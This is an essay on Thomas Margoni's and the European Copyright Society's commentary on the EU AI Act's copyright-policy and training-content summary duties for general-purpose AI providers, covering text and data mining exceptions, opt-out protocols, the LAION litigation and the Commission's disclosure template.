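# Thomas Margoni on the AI Act's copyright and transparency duties for general-purpose AI

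## What does EU law require of AI developers, and where has Margoni commented on it?

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places two copyright-related duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies and other bodies that put these models on the EU market. Such models, including the language models behind chatbots, can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a summary of the content used in training. The 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market (the DSM Directive), rather than either of these provisions, governs when a developer may train on copyright works. Much of the difficulty with the two duties comes from how they depend on that directive.

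Thomas Margoni, Research Professor of Intellectual Property Law at KU Leuven in Belgium, has written about both laws. He sits on the board of the university's Centre for IT & IP Law. According to the JUS profile *Thomas Margoni*, he mainly studies comparative and European copyright law and how AI, platforms and the spread of data change access to information.

### Margoni's writings and the status of the Opinion

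In Margoni's most detailed work on training data, *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models*, Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç (2024) followed data through three machine-learning settings, from collection to finished model, and examined how EU copyright law applies to each step. The journal accepted the article on 11 December 2023, two days after EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, so its remarks on the Act concern drafts. The researchportal.be page *Thomas Margoni* lists a second publication from 2024, "Generative AI and EU copyright law" (pp. 227–241). In a preprint, Emanuilov and Margoni consider the narrower question of whether a model infringes copyright when it memorises parts of its training data.

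Margoni's main commentary on Article 53 as enacted is a collective text, *Copyright and Generative AI* (January 2025), an Opinion of the European Copyright Society (ECS). The ECS, founded in 2012, is a group of European copyright scholars who take no money or instructions from interested parties. Its Opinions state the view of a majority of members. Séverine Dusollier, Martin Kretschmer, Margoni, Péter Mezei, João Pedro Quintais and Ole-Andreas Rognstad drafted this one, and seventeen members signed it, including all six drafters. Alexander Peukert, who was then chairing the group working on the copyright rules of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, did not take part or take a position.

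The Opinion does not attribute passages to individual drafters. According to a footnote, some signatories dispute the EU's old policy choice to treat even fleeting technical copies as reproductions. Margoni helped to write the Opinion and signed it, so he has endorsed its positions, but they are weaker evidence of what he would have written alone.

Margoni has since co-written more ECS work on the subject. The list *Margoni, T*, kept by the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam, includes a March 2026 comment on the pending court case *Like Company* and a July 2026 Opinion on lawful access, a condition of the DSM Directive's exceptions.

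### Why training a model involves copying

Copyright protects texts, pictures and recordings, but not the facts or information they contain. Kretschmer and colleagues write that, as a first approximation, most literary and artistic works on the internet from the last 70 years are under copyright. A separate EU right protects databases that took substantial investment to build.

A developer first collects data with scraping software, which opens web pages, extracts and converts the elements it needs, and saves them as a structured dataset. Every saved article or photograph is a copy. Preparing the data produces more copies, often altered. For a language model, engineers turn PDF and Word files into plain text, split the text into tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and sometimes reduce words to their stems. For an image model, they resize, crop or flip pictures, or remove the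 colour. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to fit patterns in the data. In their article's closing diagram, Kretschmer and colleagues label the probability calculation "no reproduction"; the copying that concerns the law happens in the steps around it. A developer who has to remove some works after training may need to retrain the whole model.

Article 2 of the EU's 2001 Information Society Directive gives authors control over the reproduction of their works, and the Court of Justice of the EU reads "reproduction" very broadly, to include temporary and partial copies. A developer therefore needs a licence or a statutory exception to copy them. The 2001 directive has an exception for temporary copies, but it does not cover the permanent datasets that researchers must keep so that others can replicate their results.

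The DSM Directive added two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). Article 2(2) defines TDM as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information, which "includes but is not limited to patterns, trends and correlations". The two exceptions differ in who may use them and in how much say the rightholder keeps, as Quintais (2025), in *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, sets out:

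| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, companies included |
| For what purpose | TDM for scientific research | TDM for any purpose |
| Lawful access to the material | Required | Required |
| Can a contract exclude it? | No | Yes |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes |

Under Article 4(3), a rightholder can opt a work out of the Article 4 exception by expressly reserving the right to mine it, in an appropriate manner such as a machine-readable notice. If a newspaper does this on its website, a company needs a licence to copy the articles to train a commercial model, but a university with a subscription can still mine them for research under Article 3.

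The Hamburg District Court applied this distinction in September 2024. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a non-profit that prepares datasets for machine learning, for copying one of his photographs. The court accepted LAION as a research organisation and applied the German version of Article 3. Companies also train on LAION's datasets, which raised the worry that they could rely on its research status. Margoni and his co-drafters respond in their Opinion that the dataset contained no pictures, only information about where to find them. A commercial developer still has to copy each picture itself, and would need to rely on Article 4 to do so, or on a contract if the photographer has opted out.

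### The two duties in Article 53

In the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, point (c) requires providers to have "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright and related rights". In particular, the policy must "identify and comply with" opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Point (d) requires providers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training" the model, following a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises providers.

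Kretschmer and colleagues recount that the Commission's 2021 proposal and the Council's text contained no copyright duties for AI developers, and that the European Parliament introduced such duties in June 2023 in response to generative AI. The Parliament's draft asked for a summary of the use of "training data protected under copyright law". The final wording covers training content in general, so providers don't have to work out which items in a huge dataset are under copyright before they describe it.

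Both duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) explains. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, which covers the 2026 amendments that postponed other parts of the Act, gives the same date for general-purpose models. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*.

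The duties bind providers, which CMS's *The AI Act and IP rights* describes as those who develop a model and put it on the market under their own name or trademark. Models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market fall outside the definition. So do organisations that collect data without supplying a model, such as LAION and Common Crawl, which scrapes the web on a large scale. The Opinion identifies the exclusion of these organisations as a gap, since they do some of the copying that copyright law is concerned with.

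Free and open-source models are exempt from points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1), which deal with technical documentation for the authorities and for firms that build on the model, but not from points (c) and (d). The Act also defines open source much more narrowly than usual, since any form of monetisation disqualifies a model. The ECS doubts how useful the exemption is in practice.

### Does text and data mining cover AI training?

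A duty to respect opt-outs from Article 4 makes most sense if Article 4 would otherwise permit the training, but scholars dispute whether it does. In *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law*, Stober and Dornis (2025) acknowledge that the prevailing European view favours applying the exception, but they reject that view. Quintais considers it "mostly settled" that the exception applies.

The ECS agrees with the prevailing view, within limits. In its Opinion, Margoni and his co-drafters rely first on the broad definition in Article 2(2), then on the AI Act. Recital 105, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that any use of protected content needs authorisation unless an exception applies, and mentions the opt-out in Article 4(3). Article 53(1)(c) builds the same premise into a binding rule. The drafters add that it is not obvious at first sight that all training involves a reproduction,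 but they accept that the Act assumes it does.

The exceptions permit only reproduction and, for databases, extraction, so they give no right to communicate works to the public. The ECS also reads them as ending when training ends, so that they do not cover building the trained model into a product, placing it on the market or generating outputs with it. Article 4 does not cover a chatbot's recital of a song lyric, even if the training was lawful. The drafters leave open the status of works that a model has memorised, and call for more research.

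Nicola Lucchi, a professor of comparative law in Barcelona, makes the fullest opposing case in *Generative AI and Copyright* (2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee that draws heavily on Dornis. Lucchi argues that TDM means analysis. In Lucchi's view, a researcher who scans a thousand medical articles for links between drugs and side effects is mining them, but a developer who processes the same articles so that a model can later imitate their style is not, because the model absorbs the expression that copyright protects. Lucchi adds that the Court of Justice interprets exceptions strictly, and that experiments have extracted verbatim passages and images from trained models, which suggests that copies remain inside them.

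The ECS's reading of the definition is more convincing than Lucchi's. Lucchi calls Article 2(2) narrow, but he ends his quotation at "generate information" and omits the open-ended words that follow. He also describes generative models as working from "statistical patterns learned from the training data", and patterns are the first thing the definition lists. His point about memorisation is stronger, but it concerns what remains in the model afterwards, which the ECS itself considers legally uncertain.

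The two sides disagree most about the three-step test, a rule of international and EU law that confines copyright exceptions to special cases which neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightholder. Lucchi finds that generative training fails every step: it is now routine industrial practice, its outputs compete with the works, and authors get nothing. The ECS maintains that competition from outputs is legally irrelevant to Article 4 and that only harm at the training stage counts, such as harm to the market for licensing datasets to miners. It expressly presents this as a reading of the law, not as a judgment that the result is desirable. If Lucchi is right about which harms count, Article 4 is of little use to commercial developers of generative AI, and Article 53(1)(c) requires them to honour opt-outs from an exception they could not have used.

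Lucchi replies that the AI Act cannot legalise infringing uses. That is correct, but it does not explain why the legislature wrote the duty as it did. Still, a premise in a 2024 regulation is only evidence of what a 2019 directive means, and the Court of Justice may read the directive differently. It has the chance to do so in *Like Company v Google* (Case C-250/25), on which an Advocate General has given an opinion. Lucchi concludes that generative training falls outside both exceptions, but he acknowledges that some member states and scholars argue that the plain text of Article 4 may still support certain uses where access was lawful and nobody opted out. He also reports that in a December 2024 Council survey, most member states thought the existing framework generally sufficient, although some believed that certain training uses might fall outside the exception.

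### One rule for very different kinds of machine learning

Kretschmer and colleagues make a more basic criticism, which applies however the argument about TDM is resolved. They call the EU's approach "formalistic" because it treats the copies made in machine learning as reproductions that copyright controls, with little regard for their purpose. They contrast it with the law in the United States, Canada, Singapore and Japan, which they see as more receptive to the idea of "non-consumptive" uses, in which nobody reads or enjoys the work.

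Their three case studies show how broad the single category is. The first concerns academics who study short-term letting. One such project examined holiday rental prices in Corsica from 2016 to 2019 with data from AirDNA, an American company that scrapes Airbnb listings, although Airbnb's terms forbid scraping. The output is a research paper. The second covers large language models, which can produce text that competes with the material they were trained on. In the third, a company trains software to recognise nudity or violence in pictures so that a platform can moderate them, and the output may be only a yes or a no.

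All three begin with the collection and cleaning of data. In EU law, the reproduction right, the TDM exceptions, the opt-out and the training summary all apply to this input. For outputs, the authors' diagram shows only the traditional test of whether the result is too similar to a protected work. So the maker of a nudity filter faces the same opt-outs as the maker of a chatbot, although the filter doesn't generate text or images. The law does make some distinctions, since Article 3 favours research institutions and Article 53 applies only to general-purpose models, but neither rule depends on whether a model's output can replace the works it was trained on.

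If the evidence from a 2021 project workshop is typical, the uncertainty has already affected behaviour. Some commercial developers' lawyers reportedly told them to "mine everything and then destroy the training material", because infringement is so hard to prove from a finished model. In the long run, the authors expect a fully licensed environment in the EU despite the legal exceptions, controlled by large rightholders and large AI firms. European newcomers would struggle to pay for data, and individual creators would receive very little, because each work is a tiny fraction of what a model learns from.

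They saw the draft disclosure duty as part of the same trend, since a rightholder who knows that a developer used a work can ask for money. By January 2025, Kretschmer, Margoni and the Opinion's other drafters wrote that AI training was "already moving to licensing as a default". They pointed to deals between technology firms and news publishers or image libraries, but gave no figures for how much training the deals cover.

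## What must a provider's copyright policy do to respect opt-outs?

In the 2025 Opinion of the European Copyright Society, Margoni and his co-drafters write that Article 53(1)(c) requires a provider both to put a copyright policy in place and to identify and comply with opt-outs. They read both duties broadly. In their view, putting a policy in place means not only writing it but also keeping it up to date, doing what it promises, and publishing it.

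The drafters infer that a provider's policy must be "meaningful", that is, able to guarantee that rightholders can effectively keep their content out of training. They rely on *effet utile*, the principle that courts should read EU law so that it achieves its purpose in practice. On their reading, a company that honours only the opt-outs sent through a form buried on its website is in breach even if it follows its own policy, because most authors will never find the form.

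They don't argue separately that the policy must be updated and implemented, but both requirements follow easily from the wording. Rightholders keep adding opt-outs and adopting new ways to express them, so a provider that never updated its 2025 policy would miss more of them each year. A provider also cannot "identify and comply with" opt-outs if its engineers don't follow the policy.

### Does the policy have to be public?

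A duty to publish the policy is harder to derive from the text, although the drafters call it "evident from the language of the AI Act itself". They compare point (c) with point (a), which requires providers to show technical documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Point (c) doesn't limit who may see the policy, so they conclude that the public must have access to it.

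The wording of point (d) counts against them. Providers must "draw up and make publicly available" the training-content summary, but they need only "put in place" the copyright policy (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *First Draft of the General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2024). When the legislature wanted publication, it required it expressly, and it didn't do so for the policy. The contrast with point (a) doesn't prove much either. Point (a) requires providers to hand over a document, so it has to name the authorities who receive it. Point (c) doesn't mention handing anything over, so the lack of a limit on who may see the policy is as consistent with no disclosure as with disclosure to everyone.

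*Effet utile* would have been a better basis for the case for publishing the policy. Photographers can't choose an opt-out signal that works unless they can find out which signals a company's crawler obeys. But that argument only supports publishing the practical instructions, not the full policy, which may also cover internal matters that are of no use to photographers.

The EU's Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with Article 53, ended up close to this position. Under its copyright chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), signatories promise to draw up a policy, keep it up to date, implement it, describe it in a single document and assign responsibility for it within the organisation. They also promise to publish information about their crawlers and how these handle opt-outs, but the chapter only encourages them to publish a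 summary of the policy itself.

Providers need not sign the Code of Practice, although Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* warns that refusing may bring more regulatory scrutiny. The AI Office also supervises providers that do not sign, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). Unless a court adopts the Opinion's reading, though, a provider can probably keep its full policy private.

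### Which technologies count?

Article 4(3) of the DSM Directive does not prescribe a format for opt-outs. Kneschke's case against LAION was partly about what form a valid opt-out must take. A stock photo agency had put a preview of his picture online, and its website prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". LAION's software downloaded the preview anyway in the second half of 2021.

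A person can read that prohibition easily. The Hamburg District Court, which dismissed the claim in 2024, was inclined to think that a machine could too, partly because Article 53(1)(c) mentions "state-of-the-art technologies", but it did not have to decide. The Hamburg Higher Regional Court ruled on the question on 10 December 2025. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the judges found that Kneschke had not shown that a reservation in ordinary language was machine-readable at the time of the download. The answer therefore depends on when the download happened. A company that crawls the same page today might have to obey the same sentence, since current language models read such terms without difficulty.

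Margoni was one of eight named contributors to a statement by Creative Commons, the organisation behind a widely used family of open licences. According to the statement, the terms of those licences cannot count as an Article 4 opt-out. On this view, a photographer who releases a picture under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use only has not opted it out of commercial mining, and would have to do that separately.

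The Opinion leaves the choice of technology open and recommends that the EU identify acceptable options and review them regularly, so that no single solution becomes mandatory and rightholders can use any state-of-the-art method. The Code partly does this. Signatories must use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages to avoid. They must also comply with other protocols that a European or international standards body has adopted. A protocol without that backing can still qualify if it is, in the words Freshfields quotes, "technically implementable" and "widely adopted" by rightholders, and if an EU-level process has produced general agreement on it.

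To start that process, the Commission opened a consultation on 1 December 2025 and extended its deadline to 23 January 2026, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols*. The Commission took the candidate protocols from a study by the EU Intellectual Property Office. It planned to hold workshops, publish a list of agreed protocols and review the list at least every two years, which would give the drafters the regular review they asked for. CADE Project also says the Commission would expect providers outside the Code to respect the list.

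Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* describes a "fragmented landscape" of candidate opt-out protocols. It includes the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) and TDM·AI, both designed for Article 4(3), and broader schemes such as C2PA and IPTC PLUS, which have their own vocabularies. The consultation evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*. The first workshop, in June 2026, also ended in disagreement, and the Commission delayed the second. On 19 October, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs.

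The account of the June workshop comes from Boniface de Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, a highly critical article on a technology-industry policy blog. De Champris objects that the Commission shut technology trade associations out of the workshops, and considers none of the seven protocols fit for purpose. The sharpest criticism is of two protocols to which the Commission has paid particular attention: TDMRep, which French publishers developed outside any formal standards body, and one from the Creator Assertions Working Group. De Champris argues that metadata attached to individual files is easy to alter, is often stripped out, and cannot reliably show who owns a work. Requiring such protocols would, in de Champris's view, raise costs and fragment the web, so the Commission should leave the matter to international bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which is responsible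 for the robots.txt standard.

The objection that metadata can be stripped from works is fair, but robots.txt has a worse version of this problem because the file stays on one website and never travels with a work. It also records the wishes of the site's operator, who may not own the rights to anything on it.

Many on the other side doubt that the present system protects them even when they clearly signal an opt-out. Creative Commons complains of "no respect for existing tools", such as robots.txt. In a March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called the existing EU framework insufficient to deal with licensing for generative AI and potential infringements. The European Commission replied by defending the opt-out as part of a balanced approach, but promised to examine the TDM exceptions in its review of the DSM Directive.

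### Who may opt out, and when?

Several parties can hold rights in the same work. A novelist may have licensed a book to a publisher and also belong to a collecting society, which licenses works on behalf of its members. The Opinion calls for the law to state expressly which of them can opt out. It points to a growing number of "press-release-like" reservations, in which a collecting society or publishing house announces that it reserves all its rights. A crawler that finds one of the society's songs on another website cannot connect it to the announcement. It is also unclear whether a publisher can reserve the rights in a book whose author would be happy to have it mined.

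The Code doesn't resolve this. A crawler that follows robots.txt obeys the website's operator, whether or not the author gave the operator any authority. In the LAION case, the agency, not Kneschke, had written the ban on bots, but the Higher Regional Court rejected the ban because of its form.

The timing of an opt-out matters because many rightholders had little reason to opt out before chatbots and image generators became popular. The drafters note that nobody could have fully anticipated generative AI when the EU adopted the exceptions in 2019. They ask whether an opt-out made after the mining is valid, but leave the question open.

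The law can be read in at least two ways when a rightholder opts out after a work has been copied. Article 4(2) lets a miner keep copies for as long as the mining requires, which suggests that a copy made lawfully stays lawful even if the rightholder objects later. But a developer who starts a new training run usually makes new copies, and Article 4 could apply afresh to each of them, so an opt-out would take effect from the next run onwards. The second reading seems the better compromise because it gives late opt-outs some value without obliging a company to retrain a finished model after each objection. The Code's opt-out commitments apply to crawling, so signatories do not promise to recheck the datasets they already hold.

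### Does an opt-out follow the work?

The drafters' last question is where a rightholder expresses the reservation. It may be at the source, meaning the site where the work is stored or lawfully accessible, or at the level of the work. Their example of the latter is a mechanism on the AI developer's website through which rightholders can list what they want left out.

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her website in January, and a blogger copies it without asking in February. An AI company's crawler takes the picture from the blog in March. In April, the photographer adds a robots.txt file to her site that disallows AI crawlers. She may opt out because she owns the copyright, and every signatory of the Code has promised to respect opt-outs made through robots.txt.

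She still has little protection. When the crawler copied the picture in March, there was no opt-out. (Article 4 may not cover that copying anyway, since it applies only to works to which the miner has lawful access, and the blogger had no permission.) If the crawler returns to the blog in May, it will read the blog's robots.txt file, not hers, and copy the picture again without the company breaking its promise under the Code.

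Whether the May copy infringes her copyright depends on what an opt-out applies to. Article 4(3) refers to reserving the use of *works*, and a work is the same work on any website, which favours the photographer. But the reservation must be made in an "appropriate manner", and a notice the crawler could not have found is arguably not appropriate for copies elsewhere. Following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* would not settle the matter in the company's favour, because the Code states that signatories' policies must comply with national copyright law and that signatories may be liable if they do not. The Opinion had asked for clarity on this relationship between the Code and copyright law.

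She could put the opt-out inside the image file. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, worked with the PLUS Coalition to create a "Data Mining" field for this purpose in its photo metadata standard. The field would carry over if the blogger copied the file intact, but not if the blogger took a screenshot or the blogging platform removed the metadata on upload. She could also fill in an opt-out form for each AI company, if she knew which companies to approach.

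A registry based on fingerprints would suit the photographer better. Fingerprinting software calculates a short code from a picture's content, so a resized or renamed copy produces the same or a very similar code. She would register her picture once. Developers would fingerprint the images they had collected, compare them with the registry and discard any matches, wherever they had found them. This could also catch the copy from March before the next training run. A year-long feasibility study for the Commission examined such a registry and found, Out-Law reports, that this kind of technology could help creators opt out effectively.

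Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry* stresses that the registry would complement existing methods and leave the choice to rightholders. The European Commission is cautious because it wants to avoid circumventing the Berne Convention, an international treaty that restricts states from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration. So even with a registry, developers would still have to look for other opt-out signals. Creative Commons supports an EU registry too, together with a common standard.

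Open Future's *CommonsDB Feasibility Study (Part 1)* (2025), prepared with partners including the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, proposes a registry of works that are in the public domain or under open licences, rather than works whose owners have opted out. The registry would gather the rights information that museums, archives and other repositories already hold, but not the works themselves, so that people can check whether they may reuse an item. CommonsDB could help a developer find material that is safe to use, but it wouldn't help the photographer, because a picture's absence from a list of free works does not show that anyone has reserved it.

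Her case also exposes a weakness in the Opinion's standard, because no provider could meet it in full. If a policy must *guarantee* that rightholders can effectively opt out, one that relies on robots.txt alone fails for any picture that people repost, and no method in use today recognises every copy of every work. The Act's own wording is less demanding. It requires providers to identify opt-outs "including through state-of-the-art technologies", which suggests that the duty grows as the tools improve. On that reading, a provider could rely mainly on robots.txt and agreed metadata for now, and would have to do more once a working registry existed.

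### Can a company rely on a dataset made for research?

Opt-outs would lose much of their force if companies could escape them by using datasets from research organisations, which Article 3 exempts.

LAION started from an existing American dataset of image links and descriptions. It downloaded each picture, used software to check whether the description matched, and discarded the pairs that did not. This produced a free dataset of 5.85 billion links with descriptions. The Higher Regional Court held that checking whether a picture matches its description is itself text and data mining, so it did not need to decide whether later training AI models also counts as mining. It also accepted that creating the dataset was applied research.

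Neither Hamburg court objected to companies using the dataset. The District Court said that publishing a free dataset is non-commercial "irrespective of any commercial use of the dataset by third parties" (quoted in English in Pesch 2025, *The case of LAION*).

Before the appeal, Margoni and his co-drafters had answered that such companies need to rely on Article 4 or get their own licence, because they still have to copy the pictures behind the links. The drafters call this a proportionate balance between fundamental rights, including copyright owners' rights and academic freedom.

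The appeal ruling doesn't contradict them, because the judges assessed only LAION's own downloads. The answer should also hold for a research dataset that contains the works themselves, because a company that downloads the dataset copies everything in it. It helps less when a university trains a model under Article 3 and a company then puts the finished model into a product. The company copies the model, but if the model contains no memorised works, the company might never copy a protected work. The European Copyright Society lists this situation among the matters that need further research. This gap is more serious than the one LAION's dataset seemed to open, because the company would benefit from training on reserved works without having to check for opt-outs.

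Kneschke has taken the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. According to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, presiding judge Thomas Koch confirmed that LAION's download was a reproduction, which leaves the question of whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that text and data mining means evaluating large amounts of data, while LAION's software processed one picture and one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining. The court will announce its decision on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

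Koch also said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the EU. A referral could matter more for opt-outs than the pending *Like Company* case. Advocate General Szpunar advised the Court on 3 November to reject that case's questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing indicates that Google trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). If the judges follow his advice, they may not interpret Article 4 in that case.

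## What must the training-content summary disclose?

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary without explaining how much detail is sufficient. Under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. But the recital also limits the duty, since the summary should be "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed" and must take account of trade secrets. These aims conflict because a novelist who wants to enforce her copyright needs to know whether a developer copied her book, while the developer may regard its choice of books as an advantage over competitors.

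In their 2025 Opinion for the European Copyright Society, Margoni and his co-drafters focus on the first aim. As with the copyright policy, they argue that providers must keep the summary up to date and make it meaningful. Relying again on *effet utile*, they conclude that it must include relevant information about how and when the provider respected opt-outs. They also want the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how the summary affects the assessment of lawful access, and exactly what developers must disclose about their access to training data.

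Point (d) mentions only "the content used for training", which doesn't include how a provider handles opt-outs. The drafters' inference is still reasonable given the purpose stated in recital 107. A photographer who finds her website in a summary can't tell whether she has a claim unless she knows whether the provider checked for opt-outs and, if so, whether it checked before or after she added hers.

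### The Commission's template

The Commission published the template for these summaries in July 2025, six months after the date of the Opinion. Unlike the Code of Practice, the template is mandatory. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a summary to cover all data used at any stage of training, including final adjustments, whether or not copyright protects it. The summary need not cover documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

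The provider first identifies itself and the model, and gives the amount of text, images, audio and video in very broad ranges. For text, the middle range runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The main part of the template deals with sources:

| Source of the data | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, meaning more than 3% of the public data used in that medium; a general description of the rest |
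| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages scraped by or for the provider | Names, purposes and behaviour of the crawlers; collection period; types of website; the most relevant domain names |
| Users' data | Whether the provider used it, and from which services |
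| Synthetic data | Which AI models produced it |

For scraped pages, the provider must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reports that the industry found the scope of this requirement unclear. The natural reading is a tenth of all the domains scraped, so a company that scraped ten million would have to name the top million, which it could do in a downloadable file.

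The last part of the template covers opt-outs and illegal content. Providers state whether they have signed the Code and describe what they did to respect opt-outs before and during data collection. They must include the opt-out protocols that they or their dataset suppliers honoured. They also describe how they kept out illegal material, which the Commission takes to include unauthorised uses of protected works.

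This meets several of the Opinion's demands. Providers must publish the summary by the time the model reaches the EU market and, if they train the model further, update it every six months, or sooner if the new data changes the summary materially. In the template, a provider describes how it respected opt-outs and gives the months in which its crawling began and ended, but not the date on which it started to honour a particular protocol or last checked a particular site.

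The Commission did less about lawful access. Providers must say whether their crawlers respect paywalls and password protection, which is useful evidence, but they don't have to say why they believe their access was lawful. The Commission also doesn't explain how the answers relate to the exceptions in the DSM Directive.

### How the Commission protects trade secrets

The Commission requires more detail about some data sources than others. Providers must name large public datasets because these are not secret. They do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data, because that would help competitors copy their methods. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the template's use of Open Future's own categories of data source, but criticises the Commission for reducing the level of detail and replacing precise figures with broad ranges.

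For licensed data, the Commission reasons that rightholders already know about the use because they signed the contracts. A publisher that licenses its catalogue does know, but a novelist who transferred her rights to the publisher years earlier may not. She may have a claim to part of the money. The 2025 Opinion argues that authors must receive appropriate and proportionate remuneration when someone licenses their work as training data. She would learn from the summary only that the provider had licensed some text, not from whom.

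### Can an author find out whether a provider used her work?

Readers usually cannot tell from the summary alone whether a provider used a specific work. The Commission decided against requiring details of individual works because it thought that would go beyond a "summary". The AI Office will not check whether a provider used a specific work either.

A photographer who publishes her pictures only on her own small website is unlikely to find its domain on the list, because it probably isn't in the top 10% by size. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped an unlisted domain and used protected content from it, but this is voluntary. A journalist who writes for a large newspaper is more likely to find the paper's domain on the list, but she would learn only that the provider used content from the site, not whether it used her article.

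The public datasets offer the most promising route. If a provider names a dataset and links to it, anyone with the technical skill can search it for a particular web address. This works only if the provider identifies the version it used. Common Crawl, for example, periodically publishes new collections of web pages, and a page may appear in one but not the next.

### What providers have published

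In late 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found no meaningful summaries for the new models of OpenAI, Google and Mistral, only short passages in other documentation. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and also found none from Anthropic, Meta or xAI. They found four summaries from smaller developers and added a similar document that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model but had not called a summary under the Act.

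The researchers scored these five documents by dividing the template into 242 items, such as whether the provider gives a name and, separately, whether it gives contact details. One researcher rated each item as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and another checked the result. Important items carried more weight. The researchers then combined the scores into a mark for transparency, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a mark for usefulness, which covers how easily people can obtain and understand the information.

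Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. The documents from Hugging Face, SpeakLeash and Bria AI scored between 82% and 88% for transparency and between 71% and 95% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored lowest, with 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered a question about public data by writing that it follows the law on personal information.

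The study shows that small organisations can complete the template well, which weakens any claim that it is impractical. But an author may learn little from a summary that scores highly. Bria AI earned an A for usefulness after stating that it used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little detail. The researchers graded what the providers had written, not the datasets behind it, and they acknowledge that they did not test their measures with copyright holders.

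Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the same Dublin group, reports average grades of about C for transparency and C- to D for usefulness. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template expressly requires this. Most providers that used Common Crawl didn't identify the version, so readers couldn't use the dataset to find out which websites were included either. The group's running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since counted 80 summaries and, on a preliminary analysis, 46 models that need one but have none.

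OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows what authors can now learn from a leading developer. In the field for domain names, OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", but no names, which clearly falls short of the template. It gives Common Crawl as its only large public dataset, without a version. On whether it has licences from rightholders, it ticks neither "yes" nor "no" and adds a third box, "Other". OpenAI is more forthcoming about opt-outs and says its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt. But it dates its crawled data from about March 2013 to May 2026 and doesn't disclose when in that period it began to honour opt-outs. AI Accountability Lab gave the document C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

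The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright compliance as well as safety and cybersecurity.

### When does a company have lawful access?

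Even a complete summary would leave open what counts as lawful access. Articles 3 and 4 of the DSM Directive both require it, but the directive doesn't define it. Recital 14 only gives examples: open access policies, contracts, other lawful means, and content that is freely available online. A second Opinion, the European Copyright Society's *The concept of lawful access and its implications for user freedoms* (Margoni, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026), addresses the question. Margoni is the first-named of its five authors.

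Their central argument is that lawful access can't simply mean access with the rightholder's permission. An exception lets people do something without permission, so it would be circular and achieve nothing if they needed permission before relying on it. They see this danger in some readings of *ACI Adam*, a Court of Justice ruling. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Navigating User Lawfulness in European Copyright Law* (2025) explains that the Court made lawfulness a precondition of the private copying exception.

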